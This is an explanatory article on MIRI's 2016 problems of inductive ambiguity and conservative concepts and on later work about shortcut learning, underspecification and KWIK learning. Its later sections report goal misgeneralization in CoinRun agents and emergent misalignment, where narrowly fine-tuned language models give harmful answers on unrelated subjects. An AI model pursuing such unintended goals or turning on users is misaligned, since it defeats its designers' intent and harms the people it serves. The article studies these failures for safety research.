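# Inductive Ambiguity Identification and Conservative Concepts: MIRI's 2016 Problems and Later Machine Learning

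## The two problems and what would count as solving them

Inductive ambiguity identification and conservative concepts are two research problems in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, included them in a list of eight in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The first problem is to build a learning system that detects when its training examples leave the answer to a new case open, and then asks a person. The second is to make a system learn categories narrow enough to exclude bizarre borderline cases, so that a machine told to make a screwdriver makes an ordinary one. The paper addresses systems much more capable than any that existed at the time, and it sets a correspondingly severe standard for a solution.

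### Classifiers and what they assume

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "not a cat". Engineers usually collect a training set of thousands or millions of correctly labeled inputs and run a learning algorithm, or learner, that searches for a rule reproducing those labels, rather than writing the rule by hand. The rules the learner can consider make up its hypothesis class. The class may be small, such as all the straight lines that could divide dots on a sheet of paper. For a neural network it is vast, because the network may have billions of adjustable numbers and each setting of them is a different rule.

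Engineers test the learned rule on labelled examples held back from training. A good score is a guide to future use only if the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and afterwards, comes from one source with fixed probabilities. "Independent" means that no example affects which example comes next. If both hold, a rule that errs on 1% of a large held-back set will err on about 1% of later examples, but if the source changes, the 1% figure is a poor guide to later errors.

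Many guarantees also depend on realizability, the assumption that the correct rule is in the hypothesis class. For example, a learner restricted to straight lines cannot learn a circular boundary, however many examples it gets.

### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues explain inductive ambiguity with an old story in which the US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but only because it has learned to measure brightness: all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one.

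This probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected decades of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the irrelevant feature the network learned, which is variously clouds, shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but that article introduces the story as a "legend" and describes woods with and without tanks, with no Soviet-American comparison. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting there that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anybody checked. Branwen guesses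 that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose 1964 paper reports no such failure. An earlier report from the same project discusses a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

So the story has no value as evidence about neural networks, but it still illustrates the problem well. Taylor and colleagues also report a similar case, which they heard first-hand from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory identified types of bug on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Staff had prepared different types on different days, the bubbles in the slides varied in size with the day, and the classifier was relying on the bubbles.

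Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that, when trained on the tank photographs, recognizes that it has no example of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asks the user what to do about such a picture. To make this exact, suppose each image has only two features, tank type (Soviet or US) and weather (sunny or cloudy). There are then four kinds of image, and the training set contains two of them: Soviet-sunny, labeled "Soviet", and US-cloudy, labeled "US". Exactly four classification rules fit those two labels.

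| Rule | Soviet, sunny (in training) | US, cloudy (in training) | Soviet, cloudy (unseen) | US, sunny (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank type decides | Soviet | US | Soviet | US |
| Weather decides | Soviet | US | US | Soviet |
| "Soviet" if the tank is Soviet or the day is sunny | Soviet | US | Soviet | Soviet |
| "Soviet" only if the tank is Soviet and the day is sunny | Soviet | US | US | US |

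An inductive ambiguity is a case where two or more plausible rules fit the training data but classify a new input differently. Both unseen columns are ambiguous in this sense. More data of the old kind doesn't help, since all four rules would still fit after a million more pictures of Soviet tanks in sunshine. A single picture of a US tank in sunshine, labeled "US", eliminates the weather rule. Whether it also settles how to classify a cloudy Soviet tank depends on which rules the learner considered plausible. If it considered only the first two, the tank-type rule is the only one left. If it considered all four, the first and last still fit but disagree about the cloudy Soviet tank, so the learner has to ask for a second label.

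The word "plausible" matters here because a rich enough hypothesis class always contains a rule that fits the training set perfectly and gives an odd answer on any given new input. If every fitting rule counted, every new input would be ambiguous and the learner would never stop asking. MIRI's researchers had seen this difficulty by 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein posed an earlier version of the problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The task was to find the dimensions that a training set neglects, given that set and a model of the world. In their example, a system learns human values from scenes of happy people labeled "good", and its simplest generalization also covers animatronic dolls that mimic happiness. The system should ask whether the human-shaped things have to be human, but not whether it matters that there is a breeze, even though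 the training scenes may leave both questions equally open.

Whether a case is ambiguous also depends on the training set, not on what people know. In a 2016 talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described a cat classifier whose training images show only house cats and dogs. Most adults would call a wild cat a cat, but they have years of experience outside those images, and the images alone may not support the inference.

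### A second idea, as opposed to a sharper edge

Before 2016, the field of active learning already studied how a learner can choose which examples a person should label, to find the boundary between two categories with few questions. The page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, explains why inductive ambiguity identification may be a different problem.

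Suppose the learner picks up the brightness rule first because it is simple. It then locates the boundary in the classical way, by showing the user inputs close to it. For a brightness rule, those are patches of random pixels at medium brightness. The user doesn't know what the learner is testing and truthfully answers that none of them is a tank. The learner infers that a tank requires high brightness. Although every question was efficient and every answer was correct, the learner has precisely estimated a brightness threshold, which isn't what makes something a tank.

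Arbital's alternative is a learner that notices the user might have meant any of several ideas by the same training set. A person looking at the photographs could see at least three candidates (tanks or no tanks, sun or cloud, bright or dim) and would ask which one was meant. In the toy example, the useful question is about a sunny US tank, because the two ideas classify it differently. A learner that considers only brightness has no reason to ask about it.

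### Robustness to distributional change

In the same year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described nearly the same problem in statistical terms in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A model learns from one distribution of inputs, p₀, and then operates on another, p\*. They ask for a model that often performs well on p\* and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or consult a person. One of their examples is a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings that does very poorly on noisy speech, often with high confidence.

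Taylor and colleagues wrote that their framing differs only slightly from that of Amodei and colleagues and that the underlying technical challenge is the same. This is a fair description of the research, but less fair about what would count as success. Amodei and colleagues speak of performing well "often" and of statistical assurances about how frequently failures will occur, while Taylor and colleagues want serious failures to stop.

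A change of distribution and an ambiguity can also occur separately. If the training set is half Soviet-sunny and half US-cloudy pictures, and nine in ten pictures in use are Soviet-sunny, the distribution has changed considerably but every rule in the table still gives the right answer. If one picture in ten thousand shows a cloudy Soviet tank both before and after deployment, the distribution is the same, but a training set of a few hundred photographs will probably contain no such picture, so the ambiguity remains.

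One standard remedy for distributional change fails on the toy example. If the correct label for a given input stays the same and only the frequencies of inputs change, engineers can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that will be common in use count for more. Amodei and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate has very large or infinite variance unless the two distributions are close. For a sunny US tank, p₀ is zero, so there is no training example to weight and the method gives no help with the input that matters.

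"Distribution shift" became the standard term. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which takes its account from Amodei and colleagues, cautions that the inputs can look just as they did in training while the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. Suppose the users of the tank classifier want to know whose side a tank is on, and the US Army begins to drive captured Soviet tanks. The pictures would look the same as before, but the labels the classifier learned for those tanks would be wrong.

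### The screwdriver

The problem of conservative concepts concerns a system that produces examples of a concept, rather than one that only receives inputs. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then telling it to make a screwdriver. They would like a fairly average one but fear it will make an extremely tiny one. Tiny screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to make, and the simplest rule separating screwdrivers from the other objects may not involve size.

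"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" takes the general mechanism from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimizes over many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. For example, a system that had learned to identify Soviet tanks by the brightness of the image, and was asked to produce the most convincing possible picture of one, would score well with a blank white frame.

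The obvious method is to train a classifier and then search for the object that it labels "screwdriver" with the highest confidence. But the search tends to end at objects unlike any of the training examples, where the classifier's errors have never been corrected. Adding such objects to the training set with proper labels has limited benefit, because people may find weird objects hard to judge, and the neural networks of 2016 still made errors of the same kind after training on many of them. Researchers already knew that such errors can occur very close to ordinary inputs. In her talk, Taylor showed a photograph that a classifier labelled a panda with 57% confidence, and then a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny change to the image. Another method is to reward the system for making objects that a second system cannot tell apart from the real examples. This standard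 may be too strict, because the second system might detect the exact shade of paint on a handle when the first has no way to mix it.

Taylor and colleagues want a concept between two extremes that both fail. The simplest possible concept includes tiny screwdrivers. The smallest contains only the 10,000 scanned objects, so the system reports that it cannot make a screwdriver, because it cannot copy any of those objects to the precision of the scan. They say they do not know what counts as a reasonable point in between, or whether "conservative concept" is a natural category, so anyone judging a proposed solution faces the same uncertainty.

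### How the problems connect

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a solution to the first problem could help with the second: the conservative concept could be the set of inputs that are unambiguously positive. If H\* stands for the rules that remain plausible after training, the concept is

C = { x : h(x) = positive for every h in H\* }.

In the toy example, C for "Soviet tank" contains only sunny Soviet tanks, because that is the only column where all four rules return "Soviet". A new photograph of a Soviet tank in sunshine also belongs to C.

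The two approaches then differ in how they handle inputs on which the rules disagree. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that announced the agenda, gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether cats are food. With ambiguity identification, the robot stops and asks, while with a conservative concept it assumes that cats are not food, since a cooking robot does less harm by underestimating what is edible than by overestimating it. MIRI therefore listed ambiguity identification among the ways to make a system safer by reducing its autonomy, and conservative concepts among the ways to make it safer without reducing its autonomy.

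Defaulting to "no" is safe only if someone knows which mistake is harmless. With food, it is fairly clear that wrongly saying "no" is the harmless mistake, but in a system that warns soldiers of Soviet tanks, excluding every tank seen on a cloudy day would not be cautious. The definition of C also relies on H\* containing the right rule. If all the plausible rules wrongly accept the same case, C accepts it too, and a system searching hard for an easy way to satisfy C will tend to find such cases.

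### The standard

The seven conditions for success listed below come from different parts of the paper. Taylor and colleagues concede that the guarantees they want "may seem extreme" for ordinary uses of machine learning, and a spam filter, for example, does not need them. They defend the guarantees by pointing to safety-critical systems, where one small error can be catastrophic.

1. The learner flags underdetermination, and not only strangeness. The agenda's question is how to detect cases whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data". A sunny US tank is not strange, since the training set has plenty of sun and plenty of US tanks; only the combination is missing. An oddly cropped picture of a Soviet tank in sunshine may be strange, and yet all the plausible rules agree on it.

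2. It asks rarely. The agenda calls for "querying the user only when necessary". Without this condition the problem is trivial, because a learner that sends every input to a person never makes a mistake of its own. Taylor and colleagues put no figure on "rarely". The nearest they come is their description of KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a framework in which the number of questions has a fixed limit, usually one that grows polynomially with the dimension of the hypothesis class.

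3. After some period it makes no serious mistakes. The model guarantee is that "the system makes zero significant mistakes" from a certain point on. Taylor and colleagues apply this to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels and, under an assumption only slightly weaker than i.i.d., includes the true one about 95% of the time. They reject that as insufficient. At a thousand decisions a day, 95% means about fifty sets a day without the right answer in them. What makes a mistake "significant" they leave to the application.

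4. It holds when inputs do not come from the training distribution, including when they respond to the system. The agenda describes the i.i.d. assumption as "far too strong" for general use. The illustration is that the Soviets learn of the classifier and start to disguise their tanks, imperfectly, as American ones, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. At that point any guarantee that rested on similarity between training and use is gone.

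5. It works for rich hypothesis classes, and when the true rule may be missing from them. Taylor and colleagues complain that the existing guarantees cover only simple classes, and they hope for extensions to neural networks. They also write that an ideal procedure would notice patterns in the world that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag the predictions that suffer. The captured Soviet tank shows how hard that is. In sunshine all four rules in the table return "Soviet", so there is no disagreement to detect, and all four are wrong.

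6. It does not depend on the system being too weak to find a loophole. The agenda counts as unsatisfactory, in the long term, any solution that relies on the system's ignorance of a discoverable fact or on its "inability to come up with a particular strategy". Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* applies the same worry to narrow concepts. Even a simple and conservative one might include a few dangerous instances, and strong optimization is a search for just such instances. A method that passes every test with a weak optimizer has therefore not yet met this condition.

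7. A learned concept still permits a new, ordinary instance. This is the lesson of the system that cannot make any screwdriver because it accepts only the scanned ones, and Arbital makes the same demand of a machine that has seen five burritos and has to make a sixth. The condition does for concepts what rare asking does for queries, by ruling out the solution that is safe because it does nothing.

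## Checking whether the training data settle the rule

In the tank example, a person can write out all four fitting rules and see where they disagree. Nobody can do that for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't help either, because they contain the same coincidence of tank and weather. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, note that the main mathematical theories of generalization deal with i.i.d. data, and that there are no guarantees in the general case for data from a different source. So engineers have to look for ambiguity by experiment, training the model several times and comparing the results on inputs where the candidate features indicate different labels.

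### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

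Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut because it works on held-out data from the training source but fails on systematically different data. Most people would sort the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training set favors shape over location, so the network's design decided between the rules. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears in the image.

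Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to screen for pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). A preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reported that the networks performed significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could also identify the hospital system and department an X-ray came from with extremely high accuracy. According to Geirhos and colleagues, one possible clue was a hospital-specific metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network that recognized the hospital could predict pneumonia reasonably well without learning much about the disease.

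A model may rely on such a clue for either of two reasons, and the remedy depends on which it is. The first is that the clue adds information missing from the rest of the picture. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph does not contain. If so, the rule with the fewest errors on those data has to use the ink, and every well-trained copy of the network will rely on it until somebody removes the ink from the pictures. The second is that the photograph contains enough information to give the right answer without the clue, but nothing in the training procedure favours the better rule over one that uses the clue and scores just as well.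 This second case resembles inductive ambiguity, and a few well-chosen examples can select the better rule without reducing ordinary accuracy. The pneumonia networks probably had the first problem, at least in part, because knowing the hospital helps whenever the X-ray alone leaves the diagnosis in doubt.

### Retraining the same model

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. This set of models, which they write as F\*, is close to H\*, the set of plausible rules in MIRI's problem, though F\* also includes models that make a few errors. Underspecification causes trouble when the models in F\* behave differently on data from a different distribution.

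An epidemic model shows how this can happen even if the correct rule is in the hypothesis class. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D the average number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, then β = 0.4 and D = 5 fit the counts, and so do β = 0.3 and D = 10. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from this kind of model and found fits that were identical on the early data but differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. The starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast. More precise counts from the same early weeks would not show which pair is correct, but a separate study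 of how long patients stay infectious would.

No such formula describes F\* for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. After checking that the trained copies scored nearly equally on ordinary held-out data, they gave them stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. A stress test may compare subgroups of the data, change the data's source, or alter only one feature of an input. For the tank classifier, the last kind of test would use a picture of the same tank in different weather.

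For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same starting point. The table gives the average accuracy on some of the tests, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions.

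| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed from one another over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones, so picking the copy with the best held-out score would not reliably give the most robust one.

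Two networks with similar average accuracy can still disagree about many individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and to 51% of those in ObjectNet. The higher rate on ObjectNet is encouraging for using disagreement as a warning, but a learner that asked for help whenever two copies disagreed would ask about roughly one ordinary photograph in six, and MIRI wanted it to ask only when necessary. It would also miss many errors. The two copies agreed on about 49% of ObjectNet pictures, but each was right on only about 26%, so they must have agreed on the same wrong label for at least 23%.

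The clearest link between seeds and a particular shortcut comes from experiments on BERT, a language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human judgments about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For the stress test, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two similarity scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession in some models, but only 0.3 in others. The models could therefore do the task accurately without relying strongly on a gender shortcut, and the seed had a large influence on how much they relied on one.

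They found something similar with ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The networks differed only in the random start of fine-tuning, but their results varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the fifth.

D'Amour and colleagues note that this procedure does not explore all of F\*. If retrained copies behave differently, the training data do not fully determine the rule, but even if the copies agree, there may be a rival rule that none of the runs found.

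### Why agreement between copies proves little

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect that different training runs will miss the same rival rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands, it needs four.

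Shah and colleagues built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a color photograph. One class always had a zero above a car, and the other a one above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. They then trained four network designs on the complete images and swapped parts between images to see what each network used. Swapping the photographs made no difference, but swapping the digits left the networks' scores unrelated to the correct class, which showed that all four designs had learned the digit and ignored the vehicle.

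In artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, the networks still used only the simple one. They did so even in an experiment where the simple feature could give the right answer only 95% of the time and each complex feature 100% of the time. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, but the same networks learned the complex features perfectly once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

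They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and d input features. After training, the weight on the complex feature has hardly moved from its starting value, and the weight on the simple feature is larger by a factor of roughly √d. A plausible explanation is that once the simple feature separates the classes, little error remains to drive further learning. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias more generally and rigorously established it for such networks.

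Combining several independently trained networks did not remove the bias, and the combination still ignored every complex feature. This matters for anyone using the retraining test. If five tank classifiers all learn brightness, all five will call a US tank in sunshine "Soviet", and their agreement will look like confidence. This makes it harder to detect uncertainty with ensembles, and Shah and colleagues expect the same problem to affect any method that uses a model's own outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs.

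D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simplified network mathematically and found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one trained copy, could triple that copy's error while leaving independently trained copies almost unaffected. Comparing copies would expose the attack in that setting. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, however, the most damaging small change was essentially the same for three different network designs, because all three relied on the same feature.

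Shah and colleagues designed their datasets so that one feature was much easier than the rest, and they only conjecture that the effect is as extreme in natural data. The BERT experiment suggests that it often isn't, because the seed did make a difference there. Still, an engineer cannot tell from the models' agreement alone whether the data settled the rule or the training procedure strongly favors one rule.

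### Testing for a named feature

The alternative is to choose a suspicious feature and test for it directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the dataset before anyone trains the final model, using "shortcut detectives", networks that respond to one known feature, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can separate the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the others better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests revealed shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset, but neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

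Testing at another hospital is a broader check because nobody has to name the feature first. But it can give false reassurance, since the other hospital's data may contain the same coincidence. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) shows that several COVID-19 detectors relied on medically irrelevant features, and warns that good results on external data are not enough to rule this out.

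Covering parts of the image has a similar limit. *Mask of Truth* reports that this exposed strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but that the performance figures showed none for detecting glaucoma in eye photographs. Even a network that relies on the correct region may be using the wrong feature within it.

Many research groups run none of these checks. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had tested their models on external data. Those models typically performed worse on the external data than on the internal tests.

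### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of ambiguity in systems that act. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward.

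Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward throughout training. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skillfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The result was the same for different random seeds, so retraining alone would not have revealed the problem.

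The success rate might not have revealed it either. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is little evidence that the agent had partly learned the right goal, because a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels simply because it is often on the way. The small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

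Langosco and colleagues also found that two components of a single agent had learned different wrong rules from the same data. The critic, which estimates how good the current situation is, had learned "reach the wall". It gave the highest value to positions next to the final wall, and the presence of the coin made no detectable difference. The component that chooses actions had learned "move right". When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, leaving the position that the critic had rated highest.

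Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

A little variety in the training data does not always settle the rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends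 on what the designers wanted, which the training levels do not show.

These experiments are strong evidence that ambiguous training data are common and can lead a capable system to pursue an unintended goal. They help much less with getting a system to report the ambiguity. The extra 2% of levels worked because the researchers already knew that the agent was neglecting the coin's position. The agent gave no sign of doubt as it ran past the coin, and a method that searches for a second rule would have to discover without help that the coin's position matters.

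### Narrow fine-tuning of language models

Language model developers often fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand examples of one task. These examples show how to answer one type of request, but not how to answer any other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful or otherwise unwanted behavior on a much wider range of subjects. Research in 2025 found this effect across different model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning trained only a very small add-on to the model.

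*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, gave misaligned answers outside their training subjects. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the financial model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%. A separate measurement compared each model with the original model, before fine-tuning, on 50 pairs of prepared answers, one misaligned and one aligned. Fine-tuning raised the relative probability of the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs for the medical and financial models and in 49 for the sports model. The prepared answers came from the medical model, so they are a less independent test of that model than of the other two.

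Inductive ambiguity describes these results naturally. Training examples that contain only requests for code and answers with security flaws fit the rule "harm the user" as well as they fit "write insecure code". But the models in the 2026 experiment did not adopt a broad rule consistently, since roughly two thirds to three quarters of their answers were not misaligned. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned models can be misaligned in qualitatively different ways. The paper therefore measures eight types of behavior before and after fine-tuning, and it pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one so that a general loss of ability does not count as misalignment.

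*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a remedy that changes the context of the training examples but not the examples themselves. While fine-tuning models on insecure code, the researchers added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, that read "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The idea is that this instruction already accounts for the bad code, so the examples no longer suggest that the model should behave badly without it. When tested with no system prompt, or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the models did not show emergent misalignment.

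The models had still learned the behavior, and a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it out. "You write insecure code" also brought it out to some extent, as did "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of the training examples. The data had tied the bad behavior to a context but had not settled how wide that context was, and the models extended it to prompts no designer would have meant to include. Inoculation also requires people to recognize the unwanted trait beforehand, since they have to name it in the prompt.

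## KWIK learning, which abstains with a guarantee

The tests described so far need either a person who already suspects a particular feature or retrained copies that happen to disagree. A learner with a short enough list of candidate rules can do without either. It keeps every rule that fits the labels it has seen, answers when those rules all agree, and asks a person when they don't. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, formalized this idea as KWIK learning and proved that, for several kinds of rule, a learner can avoid errors while asking a limited number of questions. Taylor and colleagues cited it as a precedent for guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and noted that it relaxes the i.i.d. assumption.

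### The protocol

A KWIK problem starts with a hypothesis class H and two numbers. The accuracy ε is the largest error that an answer may contain, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that a run fails. The learner knows all three. A run then goes as follows:

1. The environment picks a correct rule h\* from H, which the learner does not know.
2. The environment presents an input x.
3. The learner either gives an answer ŷ or returns ⊥, which means "I don't know".
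4. If the learner gives an answer, it must lie within ε of the correct output h\*(x). A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure.
5. If the learner returns ⊥, it observes the correct output, or a noisy version of it, and can learn from it.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat.

The probability that a run of a KWIK algorithm fails must be at most δ. The algorithm must also abstain at most B(ε, δ) times in a run, where B is ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

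The guarantee holds even if the environment chooses both the rule and the inputs adversarially. For example, it would hold if the Soviets watched the tank classifier at work and chose each new disguise in response, as long as some rule in H still labeled every disguised tank correctly.

Li and colleagues compare KWIK with two older frameworks. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner gets a labeled sample at the start and has to be accurate afterwards, but all the inputs come from one fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound framework, an adversary picks the inputs, and the learner always has to answer but may make a limited number of mistakes. KWIK combines the adversarial inputs of the mistake-bound framework with the accuracy of PAC, and limits the number of questions instead of mistakes. The learner may ask its questions at any time, so somebody has to remain available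 to answer them. For example, an adversary could show ten million sunny Soviet tanks before the first cloudy one.

### Eliminating rules one at a time

If H is finite and the labels contain no noise, a simple algorithm works. The learner keeps a set V of the rules that fit every label it has seen, starting with all of H. For each input x, it computes the output of every rule in V. If the outputs are all the same, it returns that output. Otherwise, it returns ⊥, observes the correct label y, and deletes every rule whose output was not y.

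This algorithm never errs and abstains at most |H| − 1 times. The correct rule h\* always agrees with the correct label, so the learner never deletes it. When all the rules in V agree, they agree with h\*, so the answer is correct. The learner returns ⊥ only when rules in V disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, so the learner deletes at least one rule after each abstention. V starts with |H| rules and always contains h\*, so the learner can delete at most |H| − 1 rules.

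The bound depends on the number of possible rules, not on the number of possible inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has a group of regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the list of customers present whether a fight will break out. With 20 customers there are 1,048,576 possible groups, but only 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so the learner asks at most 379 times.

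For the tank classifier, H contains the four rules for "Soviet" set out earlier, here called type (the correct rule), sunny, Soviet-and-sunny and Soviet-or-sunny.

| Picture | Rules in V that return "Soviet" | Rules in V that return "US" | Learner's output | Rules left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, sunny | all four | none | "Soviet" | all four |
| Soviet, cloudy | type, Soviet-or-sunny | sunny, Soviet-and-sunny | ⊥ (label: Soviet) | type, Soviet-or-sunny |
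| US, sunny | Soviet-or-sunny | type | ⊥ (label: US) | type |

The learner makes two queries, one fewer than the bound allows, and classifies every later picture correctly. The queries cover exactly the combinations missing from the training set, even though no one had specified that the weather might matter.

### When the correct rule is missing

Now suppose the engineers left out the type rule, so that H contains only the other three. For the cloudy Soviet tank, Soviet-or-sunny returns "Soviet" and the other two return "US". The learner abstains, gets the label "Soviet" and deletes those two rules, leaving only Soviet-or-sunny. From then on, it labels every US tank on a sunny day "Soviet" without asking for the correct label.

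Showing the pictures in the other order doesn't help. The label for the sunny US tank leaves only the Soviet-and-sunny rule, so the learner calls every cloudy Soviet tank American. In the original example, the learner needed two questions to rule out the alternatives to the type rule. Without the type rule, only one rule remains after the first question, so the learner stops asking.

The proof needs realizability because the step from "all the remaining rules agree" to "the answer is correct" works only if h\* is one of the remaining rules. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if h\* is outside H, but they do not require accurate answers in that case. So when the assumption fails, the learner still stops asking, but its answers may be wrong. For safety, it would be better to keep the accuracy requirement in that case and drop the limit on abstentions.

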